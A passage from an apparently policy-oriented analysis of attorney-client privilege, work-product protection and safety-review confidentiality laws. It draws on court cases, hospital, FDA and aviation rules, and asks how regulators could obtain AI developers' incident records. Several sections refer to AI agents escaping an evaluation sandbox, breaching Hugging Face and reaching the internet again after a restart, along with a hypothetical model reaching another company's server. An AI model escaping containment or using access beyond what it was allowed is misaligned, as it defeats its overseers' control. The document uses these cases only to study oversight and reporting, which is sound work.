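Work-product protection covers documents that a company or its representatives, including consultants, prepare because they expect litigation. It can apply even if no lawyer wrote or received the document. It is weaker than attorney-client privilege, because an opponent can obtain the material by showing that they have a substantial need for it and can't get the equivalent without undue hardship. Even then, the judge must protect the lawyers' opinions and legal theories. In *Upjohn*, the Court required a far stronger showing for lawyers' notes of interviews, because they reveal what the lawyer thought was important.

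The company has to prove that either protection applies. In the data-breach cases, companies lost largely because they could not.

### Investigations with two purposes

After an incident, a developer needs to know what went wrong so that it can repair its systems and its lawyers can advise on liability. One investigation can serve both purposes.

Kellogg Brown & Root (KBR), a defence contractor, had investigated allegations of inflated costs and kickbacks on military contracts in wartime Iraq. Harry Barko, who had worked for KBR and was suing it for defrauding the government, asked for the investigation files. A trial judge ordered KBR to produce them. Federal regulations required contractors to investigate such allegations, so he concluded that KBR had investigated to comply with the regulations and not to obtain legal advice.

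The D.C. Circuit's *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc.* (2014) reversed that order. It held that privilege applies if obtaining legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of an investigation, even when a regulation required the investigation. The deciding facts were that KBR's legal department had directed the work and that employees knew it was sensitive and confidential. Privilege applied even though the lawyers were KBR's own employees, non-lawyers did many of the interviews, and nobody told the interviewees that the purpose was to obtain legal advice.

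Given this ruling, an AI law that required developers to investigate every sandbox escape would not by itself let a regulator read the investigation, because a developer could put its legal department in charge and claim privilege.

Two later rulings on data breaches went against the companies. Capital One, a bank, had a contract with the security firm Mandiant to respond to any breach. After confirming a breach in July 2019, the bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and the two signed a new agreement with Mandiant. The new agreement covered the same work on the same payment terms, but Mandiant would now report to the lawyers.

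Judge Anthony Trenga's Capital One opinion (2020) affirmed an order to produce Mandiant's report. He accepted that the bank expected to be sued, but found it had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without the threat of litigation. The matching contracts were the main evidence. Capital One had also initially paid Mandiant from a fund for "business critical" expenses, and had shared the report with about 50 employees, its board, four regulators and its accountant. The case concerned only work-product protection. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* notes that the bank did not appeal.

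The second company, Clark Hill, was itself a law firm. Hackers broke into its systems in September 2017, and confidential information about a client, Guo Wengui, became public. Clark Hill's outside lawyers hired the consultancy Duff & Phelps to investigate. When Guo sued, Clark Hill claimed that the Duff & Phelps report was only for the lawyers, because the firm's usual security contractor, eSentire, had run a separate investigation for business purposes.

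In *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC* (2021), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia read the report privately and rejected both protections. He found no evidence that eSentire had ever produced findings on the cause. Clark Hill had stated in its written answers that its understanding of the attack came solely from its lawyers and their consultants. The report also included pages of advice on improving security, and the firm had shared it with IT staff and the FBI. Boasberg concluded that Clark Hill had "papered the arrangement using its attorneys".

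Boasberg relied on the D.C. Circuit's definition of privilege in the KBR case, so the two rulings are easier to reconcile than they look. KBR's investigators collected information from employees on behalf of the company's lawyers, while Duff & Phelps provided its own expertise. Courts extend privilege to a consultant who helps a lawyer understand the client's information, as a translator would, but not when the client really wants the consultant's own technical advice. An expert who explains why a sandbox failed seems closer to Duff & Phelps. Interviews about who approved a restart, and whether that broke the law, would be closer to KBR's investigation.

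A more recent appeals ruling favours companies. *Court Upholds Privilege in Internal Investigations* (Heller, Ongun and colleagues, 2025) describes how FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, began two internal investigations after federal prosecutors brought charges in a corruption case. Shareholders asked for the files, and a trial judge ordered the company to produce them because it had later used the findings for business decisions. In October 2025 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states, overturned the order. Haynes Boone's *Importance of Attorney Oversight to Maintain Privilege Over Internal Investigations* (2025) interprets the ruling as protecting an investigation that lawyers direct for a clear legal purpose, even if it also serves a business purpose. The court also wrote, "There is no such thing as legal advice without facts", which Crowell & Moring's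 *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege Protections During Internal Investigations* (2025) identifies as a main lesson.

FirstEnergy's lawyers were investigating possible crimes, not a technical fault, so the ruling may not change much for breach reports. It does weaken the argument that a company gives up protection by acting on what it learned from an investigation. Goldstein and Kutcher (2025) write in *6th Circ. FirstEnergy Ruling Protects Key Legal Privileges* that the court took the unusual step of intervening mid-case because it considered predictable standards essential. But the standards are still far from predictable. The federal appeals court that covers California, where several of the largest developers are based, asks whether legal advice was the primary purpose of a communication, and has not decided whether to adopt the D.C. Circuit's looser wording.

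### One factual report and one legal report

Companies usually protect their lawyers' work by running two investigations, as Target did. One produces a factual report that outsiders may obtain, and the other produces a separate report for the lawyers. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) calls Target's success in court an exception at a time when federal trial courts often ordered companies to produce their breach reports.

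The two investigations have to be separate in practice. Trenga suggested using different contractors, assignments or teams, and quoted an insurance specialist who had told Law360 that a breach investigation should "look and feel different" from a security contractor's normal work. Capital One had objected that the ruling would push companies to hire unfamiliar investigators, and breach lawyers later said in interviews that some companies were doing so.

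For an outsider, this practice is much better than a single report under a lawyer's control, if the factual report is thorough. A company has a reason to make it thorough, since Clark Hill lost largely because it had nothing else that explained the attack. But once the factual report is good enough to satisfy a judge, the company may prefer to leave the most awkward analysis to the lawyers' team.

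Releasing the factual report can also jeopardize the legal report's protection. Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* cites a 2023 ruling in New Jersey in which a company that disclosed a short forensic report lost work-product protection for the full one. A cautious lawyer may therefore keep the factual report short or avoid overlap between its contents and the legal report's.

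Even careful companies often fail to keep their data breach investigations privileged. In 2023, the restaurant and hotel company McMenamins argued unsuccessfully that its case resembled the few that companies had won, including Target's, according to McGuireWoods' *Can Any Data Breach Investigation Report Deserve Protection?* But Debevoise, the law firm that represented Capital One, advises in *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) that there is still a way to protect such investigations.

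### The crime-fraud exception

The exception Judge Williams applied to Meta covers only advice that helps with continuing or future wrongdoing. A developer that has already broken the law may therefore ask a lawyer in confidence about the consequences, but not for help writing an incident report it knows to be false.

A court usually applies the crime-fraud exception in two stages. The party seeking the documents first needs enough evidence to justify a judge reading them in private. The judge then decides whether they show, to roughly the level of probable cause, that the client was using the legal advice for wrongdoing. Judges can read the same documents and disagree, as the conflicting rulings on Meta's research showed. A regulator could use the exception after a leak or an accidental disclosure, but the exception would be a poor basis for routine access because the regulator needs evidence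 of misconduct before seeing the file.

### The rulings on OpenAI's messages

In October 2025, a court in New York applied these rules to working files that OpenAI had withheld in litigation where authors and news publishers are suing it for copyright infringement. Favro describes the rulings in detail in *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*.

One document was a spreadsheet of prompts and the model's outputs. OpenAI said its staff and lawyers had generated the prompts after in-house counsel advised them to work together on copyright compliance. The court ordered OpenAI to produce the spreadsheet. It had no comments from lawyers, and two notes suggesting that someone contact counsel did not make it legal advice. Most evaluation results look much like this spreadsheet, so a developer would probably struggle to withhold them merely because a lawyer had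 suggested the test.

OpenAI had also set up a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, at its general counsel's direction. The company wanted to withhold the channel's messages as legal advice, but the court judged each message separately. It protected some and released others in which no one sought or gave legal advice.

Some of the disputed messages concerned model safety and training. The court did not protect a few of these in which employees considered ignoring legal advice without saying what the advice was. It protected messages that revealed lawyers' concerns about model safety. Favro recommends that when companies create privileged documents, they label them and add a sentence explaining their purpose. If developers follow this advice, outsiders may find later disputes harder to win, though a label cannot make an ordinary test result privileged.

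### Privilege against the AI Office

Under European Union law, privilege covers fewer lawyers. In 2003, European Commission officials inspected the British offices of the chemical companies Akzo Nobel and Akcros, its subsidiary, in a competition case. They copied emails between Akcros' general manager and a lawyer employed by Akzo. In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals and Akcros Chemicals v Commission* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that privilege did not protect the emails. The court reasoned that a lawyer who depends on the company for a living cannot be as independent as an outside lawyer, even if he belongs to a bar association with strict rules, as Akzo's lawyer did.

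In European Commission competition cases, privilege covers only communications with an independent lawyer, made for the client's rights of defence. The lawyer must also have a right to practise in the European Economic Area, which excludes most US lawyers at American law firms. If the same rules apply under the AI Act, an American developer could withhold an in-house lawyer's analysis as privileged from the Federal Trade Commission but not from the AI Office.

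Nobody yet knows whether EU protections for legal privilege apply when the European Commission seeks AI developers' records. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission evaluates general-purpose models and conducts cases that may end in a fine. It came into force on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation has no provision on legal privilege, but little can be inferred from the omission. It does not govern ordinary requests for information under Article 91, and the EU's competition rules did not mention privilege either when the Court of Justice first recognised it in 1982.

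A developer would have a reasonable argument that some privilege applies, and Madden's *The EU AI Act's disclosure requirements and legal privilege* discusses privilege as a possible exception to the duty to provide documents. The argument would be weak for the technical documentation that Article 53 requires, because the developer writes it to comply with the Act and must give it to the AI Office on request.

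The new regulation does treat in-house lawyers differently from outside ones when the Commission accuses a developer of breaking the rules. Only named outside lawyers and experts, who must not be the developer's employees, may then see the unredacted case file. This rule protects other companies' secrets and is unrelated to privilege, but it suggests that the Commission still doubts in-house lawyers' independence.

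### What a statute can change

A law that entitles officials to "all records" would probably not reach privileged ones unless the legislature explicitly included them. In *Upjohn*, the IRS had broad power to demand documents, but the Supreme Court held that the usual protections still applied because nothing in the statute suggested that Congress meant to remove them.

The objection to overriding privilege is that staff would tell lawyers less. The Court warned in *Upjohn*, quoting an older case, that if opponents could read lawyers' files, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten". The breach lawyers who asked for no final report were already avoiding written records under the existing rules. A full override would probably make this worse, and it would give officials legal advice they rarely need to judge whether a model is safe. A narrower override could cover the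 factual parts of a post-incident analysis and keep the legal advice privileged.

The law could instead require a new factual report, separate from any legal advice. After the KBR ruling, telling the developer to investigate would not be enough. The law should require a document addressed to the regulator that gives the timeline, the cause, the evidence for that cause and the repairs. The developer would have little basis for claiming privilege, because a report that a company writes for an official is not a confidential communication with a lawyer. The EU's Code of Practice already contains a similar provision.

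The statute should also bar a developer from leaving out a fact because it learned it through its lawyers. Clark Hill tried to withhold the cause of its breach on this ground. This remedy interferes least with legal advice, but it produces another document written by the company, so the regulator still needs the underlying records to check it.

A privilege log usually gives the author, recipients, date and subject of each document that a company withholds. An outsider seeking the records can then challenge doubtful entries, and a judge can read those documents in private. The log is useful only if it comes soon and somebody checks it, as the many files Meta wrongly withheld suggest. An AI law could set a deadline of a few weeks for the log and send disputes to an independent reviewer who has no other role in the case.

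California would need to draft this carefully, because section 915 of its Evidence Code generally prevents a judge from requiring a party to reveal a communication to decide whether attorney-client privilege covers it. The Commission's new regulation has a useful model for the penalty. In cases that may lead to a fine, the Commission can require a company to justify each claim that a document is confidential and to describe each redaction. If the company fails to, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. That rule covers business secrets, but a legislature could apply the same approach to privilege.

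**Disclosure without waiver.** A company normally loses privilege over a document by showing it to an outsider. Most federal appeals courts apply this rule even when the outsider is a government agency, so a company that cooperates with a regulator may have to give the same document to people who are suing it. Capital One had shared its report with four regulators and Clark Hill had shared its report with the FBI, but both courts ruled against the companies on other grounds and did not decide whether sharing the reports had waived privilege.

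Congress removed this risk for banks. Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), a person who gives information to a federal or state banking supervisor as part of the supervisory process keeps any privilege over it against everyone else. The supervisor can read a bank's internal legal analysis, but the bank's customers and shareholders cannot use that disclosure to demand a copy. The provision also covers disclosures to foreign banking authorities. A similar law for AI developers could name the EU's AI Office, so that a developer could answer its requests without losing privilege in American courts.

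The banking rule does not itself require banks to hand over privileged documents. Supervisors have long claimed the power to demand them, which some bank lawyers dispute. A non-waiver rule for AI would similarly make disclosure safer but not compulsory. Without such a rule, a developer would probably withhold a privileged analysis from both the regulator and people harmed by its model, though those people might still complain that the rule lets only the regulator read it.

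### Why a state's promise may not be enough

California could pass its own non-waiver rule for documents that developers give to its Office of Emergency Services. Its courts would follow the rule, but federal courts would not always have to. Under Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, state privilege law applies in a civil case only where state law governs the claim. If shareholders sued a developer under federal securities law, as FirstEnergy's did, the judge would apply federal privilege law and might decide that the developer had waived its privilege by sharing the documents. Work-product protection in federal court follows federal rules even when the claim comes from state law.

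Rule 502(c) may help in some cases, because a disclosure in a "state proceeding" does not waive privilege in federal court if it would not do so under that state's law. But a routine filing with a state agency may not count as a proceeding, and a careful lawyer would not rely on the rule. Congress could settle the matter with a rule like the one for banks. Until it does, a developer's lawyers have good reason to advise against voluntarily giving privileged material to a state.

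### When the lawyers commission the only analysis

Suppose a model escapes from its sandbox and reaches another company's server. The next day, the developer's outside lawyers hire a forensic firm. The firm copies the affected machines, reconstructs the escape and writes a single report for the lawyers on the cause and the necessary repairs. The lawyers add a memo on the developer's legal exposure and pass the list of repairs to the engineers. Nobody else writes an analysis. A US regulator with subpoena power then asks for the machine copies, the report, the memo and the list of repairs.

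| What the regulator asks for | Likely result under current US law | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Original logs, transcripts, alerts and tickets | The developer must produce them | They exist for ordinary business reasons |
| Engineers' accounts of what they saw and did | The regulator can question them | Facts are not privileged |
| The list of repairs and the resulting code changes | The developer must probably produce them | Engineers used them to fix the system |
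| Written answers on the cause | Probably, but the developer may resist | It may know the cause only through its lawyers' experts |
| The forensic report | Uncertain | It has both a technical and a legal purpose |
| The lawyers' interview notes | Almost certainly not | They reveal communications and the lawyers' thinking |
| The memo on legal exposure | No, unless the crime-fraud exception applies | It is legal advice |

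The regulator would have a good case for obtaining the forensic report. As in *Clark Hill*, the report is the only full account of the incident, it recommends repairs, and the developer needed the forensic firm's technical knowledge. The developer could answer that it had no earlier contract with the firm and that its engineers received only the list of repairs, not the report. A judge who followed *Clark Hill* would probably order the developer to produce the report, but one who gave more weight to the FirstEnergy ruling might not.

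If only work-product protection applied, the regulator could also argue that it had a substantial need for the material. If the engineers rebuilt the affected machines after the forensic firm copied them, the copies would be the only evidence of how the model got out, and the regulator could not recreate them. The regulator would then have a strong claim to the copies and a reasonable one to the factual parts of the report, though the judge would still remove the lawyers' opinions.

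Without the report, the regulator could still reconstruct much of what happened from the logs and interviews. It would need time and specialist staff, as METR did for the Hugging Face breach, and it might unknowingly reach a different conclusion from the developer's own experts. Going to court for the report is also slow. Capital One's opponents won an order for Mandiant's report about nine months after it was finished, and Guo won his order more than three years after the attack on Clark Hill.

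## Safety reviews that the law keeps confidential

A company may be able to withhold a safety record even when legal privilege does not apply. Some statutes keep internal safety reviews confidential because legislators feared that staff would stop reporting errors if opponents could use their words against them. American hospitals have had a federal law of this kind since 2005. Their disputes over it show that organizations can also use a protected review to withhold records that outsiders would otherwise see.

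### Why staff may need protection to report

The person who makes a mistake is often the only one who knows about it. If a nurse picks up the wrong drug but notices in time, no patient is injured and the medical record usually shows nothing, so her hospital will learn of the near miss only if she reports it. Reporting it may expose her to discipline and the hospital to a lawsuit, while most of the benefit goes to future patients, so she might understandably say nothing.

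Defenders of confidentiality argue that she would not have written her report without it. They conclude that patients and regulators lose nothing by being barred from reading the report, and that everyone gains from what the hospital learns.

Congress acted after the Institute of Medicine estimated in 1999 that medical errors killed up to 98,000 Americans a year. Most of those errors came from faulty systems rather than reckless individuals, as Justice Scott recounted in *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), a Kentucky case about the resulting law. Lawsuits are a poor way to find such faults because they begin only after someone has been hurt and focus on who was negligent. Peer review, in which doctors judge a colleague's work, also focuses on individuals. Hospitals can also pool confidential reports. If an infusion pump fails once in each of 20 hospitals, each hospital may blame bad luck, but someone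 who reads all 20 reports may see a defect.

In another Kentucky case, *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse* (2016), Justice Keller quotes a Senate committee's warning that without broad protection "errors will continue to be hidden and errors will be repeated".

The candour argument applies to AI developers too. On June 27, on-call staff at OpenAI advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation that later led to the Hugging Face breach. An engineer who makes a similar judgment and expects a regulator and plaintiffs' lawyers to read the ticket may write only one line, or telephone a colleague instead. But software records much of what an AI agent does whether or not anyone reports it. The argument for confidentiality is therefore strong for engineers' opinions and doubts but weak for transcripts and system logs.

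### How a hospital record becomes protected

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 creates a category of confidential material called "patient safety work product". A hospital usually creates it in four steps:

1. The hospital signs up with a patient safety organisation, an outside body that collects reports from many hospitals, looks for patterns and sends back advice.
2. It sets up a "patient safety evaluation system", its internal process for collecting and analysing information to send to that body.
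3. Staff prepare a report or analysis for the purpose of sending it, and document that they collected it within the system.
4. The hospital sends it.

Protection begins at the third step, so that hospitals need not rush to send everything to the patient safety organisation to make it confidential. The material must also be capable of improving safety or the quality of care, a requirement that is easy to meet. The Act separately protects what the organisation produces and anything that would reveal the deliberations inside the hospital's system.

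Neither a court nor a regulator can obtain the protected material with an ordinary subpoena, even in a disciplinary case against the hospital. The hospital may not release it either, apart from some listed exceptions. When the Kentucky court decided *Tibbs*, anyone who knowingly or recklessly disclosed identifiable material faced a penalty of up to $11,000 per violation.

According to the U.S. Code, the Act's definition of patient safety work product excludes medical records, billing and discharge information, and "any other original patient or provider record". It also excludes information that the hospital collects or keeps separately from its evaluation system, and sending a copy to the patient safety organisation does not make that information confidential.

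Whether a document qualifies often depends on why someone wrote it. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave examples in its guidance, HHS's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016):

| Information | Open if staff prepare it for | May be confidential if staff prepare it only for |
|---|---|---|
| Who was present at an incident | Routine staffing schedules | A study of staffing levels and medication errors |
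| Written accounts by witnesses | The hospital's handling of legal claims | A search for contributing factors |
| How a piece of equipment was working | Maintenance logs | A comparison with rare faults elsewhere |
| Patients' allergic reactions | Their medical records | A check on whether staff followed a new procedure |

In each row, the right-hand column assumes that the hospital is preparing the material for its patient safety organisation. A witness's written account could fall in either column, but an outsider could read it only if it was not prepared for that organisation. In both cases, the witness can still testify about what she saw.

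### Records that another law already requires

A test based on purpose encourages organizations to reclassify records as confidential. HHS wrote its guidance partly because it thought some hospitals were misusing the Act. Some appeared to keep legally required records only inside the protected system, telling regulators that they met the requirement but refusing to disclose them because they were confidential. Others appeared to write a required record outside the system, put a copy inside it, destroy the original and then refuse to hand over the copy.

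HHS rejected both practices. Congress had meant to protect the additional information that hospitals create voluntarily, so a record that another law requires remains open wherever the hospital keeps it. If the original outside the system disappears while the hospital must still keep it, the copy inside loses its protection. HHS acknowledged that this reversed its earlier view that such a copy would stay confidential.

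Hospitals should therefore keep two sets of records, one for their legal duties and one for voluntary safety work. If staff copy facts from a required incident form into the protected system and analyse them there, the analysis and the copied facts are confidential, but the original form is not. The Federal Register's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008), the original rule under the Act, likewise warned that a protected analysis does not excuse a hospital from doing similar work outside the system when another law requires it.

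Two points in the HHS guidance should caution anyone drafting an AI law. First, hospitals find it easy to separate required from voluntary records when a law asks for a particular form or data, and hard when the law is vague. Second, some laws require a hospital to report an event but not to keep the report. Because the hospital's duty ends once it has reported the event, the form is confidential if the hospital later collects it in its protected system. If a state combined a reporting duty as limited as the one in California's SB 53 with a hospital-style privilege, nearly all the analysis of an escape could become confidential.

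### The Kentucky cases

Luvetta Goff died of complications from back surgery at the University of Kentucky Hospital in January 2011. A surgical nurse entered a report in the hospital's protected system the same day. The hospital filed all its incident reports through this system, which automatically sent them to its patient safety organisation every 45 days. When Goff's estate sued the surgeons and asked for the report, the surgeons replied that it was confidential under the federal Act.

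An appeals court held that the Act protects only documents that contain a "self-examining analysis". In *Tibbs*, the Kentucky Supreme Court found no such limit. But the state requires hospitals to maintain incident investigation reports, and three of the six justices concluded that a hospital cannot make that information confidential by storing it only in a protected database. They told the trial judge to read the report privately and separate the required information from the rest. A fourth justice agreed only with the result.

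The two dissenters agreed that patients were entitled to the required information. They objected to judges searching the protected system for it, which they thought would discourage hospitals from taking part. They would have made the hospital produce the information from its ordinary records.

The surgeons asked the US Supreme Court to intervene. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, their lawyers, Thro, Butler and colleagues (2015), argued that Congress had offered hospitals the privilege so that they would share what they knew about errors. A patient safety organisation and the American Medical Association argued in a supporting brief that the Kentucky ruling undermined efforts to reduce patient deaths (Univ. HealthSystem Safety Intelligence PSO and AMA, 2015). The Court declined to hear the case.

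The Kentucky Supreme Court settled on a compromise in *Clouse*, which concerned a patient who died after keyhole surgery. A trial judge had ordered the hospital to hand over everything it had not created for the "sole purpose" of reporting to a patient safety organisation. The Supreme Court set aside the order and replaced that test with a procedure. If the hospital proves it has met its state record-keeping duties, the judge has no reason to examine the protected system. If it cannot, the judge may examine the protected documents in private and release the information that state-required reports usually contain. The person seeking the documents then has to show what those reports usually contain.

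This is a sensible way to discourage misuse, because a hospital protects its confidential files by keeping good open ones. How well it works depends on what the state requires the open files to contain.

According to the Kentucky Court of Appeals (2017), the state Supreme Court ruled three times in three years on "thorny questions" about the confidentiality of safety reviews. In one of these cases, a family sued doctors over a baby's brain injury, and the doctors sought a hospital risk manager's interview notes. The risk manager had made the notes for a root cause analysis, a review of why an error happened, but the court let the doctors have them, according to Horty Springer's *Frankfort Reg'l Med. Ctr. v. Shepherd* (2016).

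In December 2025 the court considered the root cause analysis itself. In May 2022 Marietta Jones had fallen and broken her hip on her way to the bathroom at a Baptist Health hospital in Paducah. Her illness had left her confused, so she did not remember the fall, and her medical record did not say where or how it happened. The hospital claimed that its eight-page incident report and 40-page root cause analysis were both confidential.

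In *Baptist Healthcare System, Inc. v. Kitchen* (2025), the court ordered a hospital to produce an incident report about a fall. Justice Bisig wrote that staff had made the report on the day of the fall under a state duty to track incidents. The hospital had argued that falls were not "incidents" because the state rule mentioned only transfusion reactions, drug reactions and medication errors, but the court held that these were just examples. A drafter can avoid that argument by stating that the list is incomplete.

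The root cause analysis stayed confidential, including its factual passages. The trial judge had ordered the hospital to release those passages because Jones needed them, but the Supreme Court found no exception in the Act for facts or for a litigant's need. In that respect the privilege is stronger than work-product protection. Jones could still question staff and ask for other documents.

The ruling gives hospitals a reason to keep the incident report short and put everything sensitive into the analysis. If a law required an AI developer to write such a ticket, a developer with the same protection would probably have to produce its first ticket about an escape, but could withhold the explanation of why the safeguards failed.

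Kentucky has also strengthened its own peer review privilege. State courts used to refuse to apply it in malpractice suits, but the legislature extended it to "any civil action" in 2018. According to DBL Law's *KY Supreme Court Expands Medical Peer Review Privilege*, the state Supreme Court applied it broadly in 2021, and the firm expects more open discussion and safer care as a result. Even this wider privilege did not cover the report of Jones' fall, because the report described what happened without judging anyone's work.

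### A regulator without the error reports

Unlike these Kentucky disputes, which involved malpractice suits, an Illinois case that Scott describes in *Tibbs* began with a regulator's request. The state department that licenses pharmacists asked Walgreens, a pharmacy chain, for reports of medication errors by three pharmacists. Walgreens swore that its only such reports were in a system that sent them to a patient safety organisation. In 2012 a state appeals court held that the reports were confidential, and the regulator did not get them.

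Kentucky had a record-keeping rule for hospitals that predated the privilege, and judges could use it to decide which records had to stay open. The Illinois regulator had no comparable rule to rely on, because the state did not require pharmacies to file incident reports with it.

Under the state AI laws, developers are closer to the pharmacies than to the hospitals, so a privilege modelled on the hospital statute would leave judges with little required information to separate out. Logs that a developer keeps to run its systems should still be open as original records, but the June 27 ticket's closing note or an engineer's explanation of the July 7 restart could easily become confidential. A legislature that wants to protect AI safety reviews should therefore first decide which records developers must always keep open.

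### Florida's right to know

Florida voters took the opposite approach in 2004. Amendment 7 to the state constitution gives patients access to "any records made or received in the course of business" by a hospital or doctor that relate to an adverse medical incident. The definition covers negligence and any other act or failure that "caused or could have caused" injury or death, so it includes near misses. It also expressly includes incidents that a hospital's peer review, risk management or quality committee has examined. Other patients' identities stay confidential.

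This content-based definition was bound to conflict with the federal Act. Katten's *Florida Supreme Court Rules That Hospital Adverse Medical Incidents* describes a malpractice suit in which a Jacksonville hospital handed over some documents but withheld others, mostly "occurrence reports". The hospital said it had sent the withheld documents to its patient safety organisation.

The Florida Supreme Court ruled for the patient's side in January 2017. A hospital cannot use its "unilateral decision of where to place the documents" to withhold documents that state law makes available, according to Justia's summary of *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc* (2017). The court also held that Congress had not intended the Act to override Amendment 7. The US Supreme Court declined to review the ruling that October, so the ruling still limits the federal privilege in Florida's courts,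 as Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected* notes.

The law firm Holland & Knight (2017) complained that the Florida court had "sidestepped the Supremacy Clause", the part of the US Constitution that makes federal law prevail over state law. This objection is serious because if every state could open protected records by passing a broad right of access, hospitals could not rely on Congress's promise of confidentiality when they asked staff to speak freely.

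The federal appeals court that covers Florida has since read the privilege more broadly. It held in *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024) that a document can remain confidential even if the hospital also uses it for purposes other than reporting to a patient safety organisation. That case was a doctor's employment dispute and did not overturn *Charles*, so a hospital might now have to produce a review in a Florida state court but be able to withhold it in a federal one.

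The Florida Supreme Court went further in *Edwards v. Thomas* (October 2017). A patient had been injured in gallbladder surgery, and the hospital's lawyers had asked outside doctors to review the care. A lower court held that these reviews were not part of the hospital's normal business and so fell outside Amendment 7. The Supreme Court disagreed and ordered the hospital to produce them. The reviews gave doctors' opinions of the treatment, not the lawyers' thinking.

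Hospitals had some reason to be surprised, because the court's 2004 opinion on the amendment, quoted in Holland & Knight's note, found no evidence of any intent to affect attorney-client privilege. *Edwards* does not abolish that privilege, and a lawyer's advice about the case would still be confidential. But the hospital could not keep an expert's account of an incident from the patient just because a lawyer had commissioned it. In the earlier example of a forensic report on an escaped model, a rule like Florida's would give outsiders a much stronger claim to the report.

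Amendment 7 gives the right of access to patients, who usually want records about a particular injury, and it does not protect the nurse who wrote them. An AI law could use the same broad definition but limit who may read the records and how they may use them.

### Audits that FDA inspectors could not routinely read

For decades, FDA offered medical device makers a narrower kind of confidentiality. Its inspectors could see most quality records, but the rules exempted reports of internal quality audits, management reviews and supplier audits. FDA could instead ask a senior manager to certify in writing that the company had carried out and documented these reviews and audits on stated dates and had made any necessary corrections. The exemption did not cover the company's procedures for the reviews and audits.

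The exemption ended when FDA switched to ISO 13485 in February 2026. Manufacturers had asked FDA to keep it because they feared that auditors would write for the inspector instead of for the managers who had to fix the problems. FDA answered that the standard has no such exemption, and that many companies already show these reports to regulators in other countries or to the auditors those regulators rely on.

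FDA's argument is the stronger one for companies that sell abroad. If their audits were frank even when a foreign regulator could read them, the old exemption was probably not what made them frank. A small manufacturer that sells only in the United States has more reason to worry. Its auditor may now soften the kind of sentence an inspector would want to read, such as "management has ignored this problem for two years".

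The old certificate would be a weak safeguard for AI. OpenAI could have truthfully certified that its staff had reviewed the July 5 compromise and made corrections before resuming testing on July 7. But the agents were back on the internet by July 8, and an outsider would have had to read the review to see what the staff had missed.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

Aviation relies more on limiting how officials use a report. Since 1976 the US space agency NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates pilots and airlines. The FAA chose NASA because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports, then publishes many of them in a searchable database. The public can therefore read what happened, which it cannot do with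 a hospital's patient safety work product.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who file them, unless they concern an accident or a crime. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it will still waive the penalty for a pilot who reported the event, on these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unfit to fly.
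- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it.

Even then, the FAA may record a finding that the pilot broke the rules. The immunity covers the fine or suspension but does not prevent lawsuits.

Airlines run similar programmes of their own. A committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the union decides how to respond to each report. These programmes generally exclude crimes, drug or alcohol use, and deliberate falsification. Airlines can also voluntarily collect data from routine flights to look for unsafe patterns. Under another FAA rule, the agency will not use this data for enforcement against the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

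Federal law also restricts the FAA from releasing information that airlines submit voluntarily, but plaintiffs can sometimes still obtain it in a lawsuit. After a Comair jet crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, a federal judge refused to recognise a privilege for pilots' reports made under a voluntary reporting programme. A judge in an earlier case, about a crash in Colombia, had recognised a limited privilege. Airline staff have therefore been fairly well protected from the regulator, but much less sure whether a plaintiff's lawyer could read their reports.

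### What happened to reporting when the rules changed

The judges in *Tibbs* and *Clouse* relied on what Congress expected staff to do rather than on counts of reports. Some of the best-known counts come from Denmark. Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported their own errors risked punishment and publicity. A new law then made their reports confidential and protected the controllers from punishment, but also made it an offence not to report. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg of Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, wrote that reports rose from 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the year after.

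The figures exaggerate the increase, because controllers began to report many kinds of event that they had not reported before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together, which were made in both periods, roughly tripled, from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50, according to Nørbjerg. This is a simple before-and-after comparison by someone at the organisation concerned, and it cannot separate the effects of confidentiality, immunity and the new duty to report, all of which may have contributed.

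American hospital data suggest that fear only partly explains why staff don't report incidents. In 2012 the HHS inspector general compared harm to Medicare patients in October 2008 with the hospitals' own incident reports, and found that staff had not reported about 86 percent of the events. According to hospital administrators, staff had not thought most of the unreported events needed a report. About a quarter were of a kind that staff usually did report.

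Those patients were in hospital just before the main rule under the 2005 Act took effect, so the study does not test whether the Act worked. Administrators may also have been reluctant to say that their staff were afraid. But if most unreported events are missed because staff don't recognise them as reportable, a clear definition and some training may produce more reports than a new privilege would. GM's engineers similarly did not recognise a stalling car as reportable, because they saw it as an inconvenience.

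### Protecting people or protecting documents

A legislature that accepts the candour argument must still decide whom to protect. An engineer may fear losing her job or seeing her name in a lawsuit, while her employer fears fines and damages. The hospital statute addresses both sets of fears by making the document confidential, so a regulator such as the one in Illinois may learn nothing from it. The aviation rules mainly protect the person who reports.

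For AI, the second approach would let a regulator read the June 27 ticket. OpenAI could not punish the engineer who wrote it honestly, and officials could not use it to penalise her personally. As in aviation, the protection should not cover crimes, deliberate misconduct or false reports. The law could also stop plaintiffs from using her opinions, such as a guess that the sandbox was badly designed, as evidence against the company. They could still use the logs and the sequence of events.

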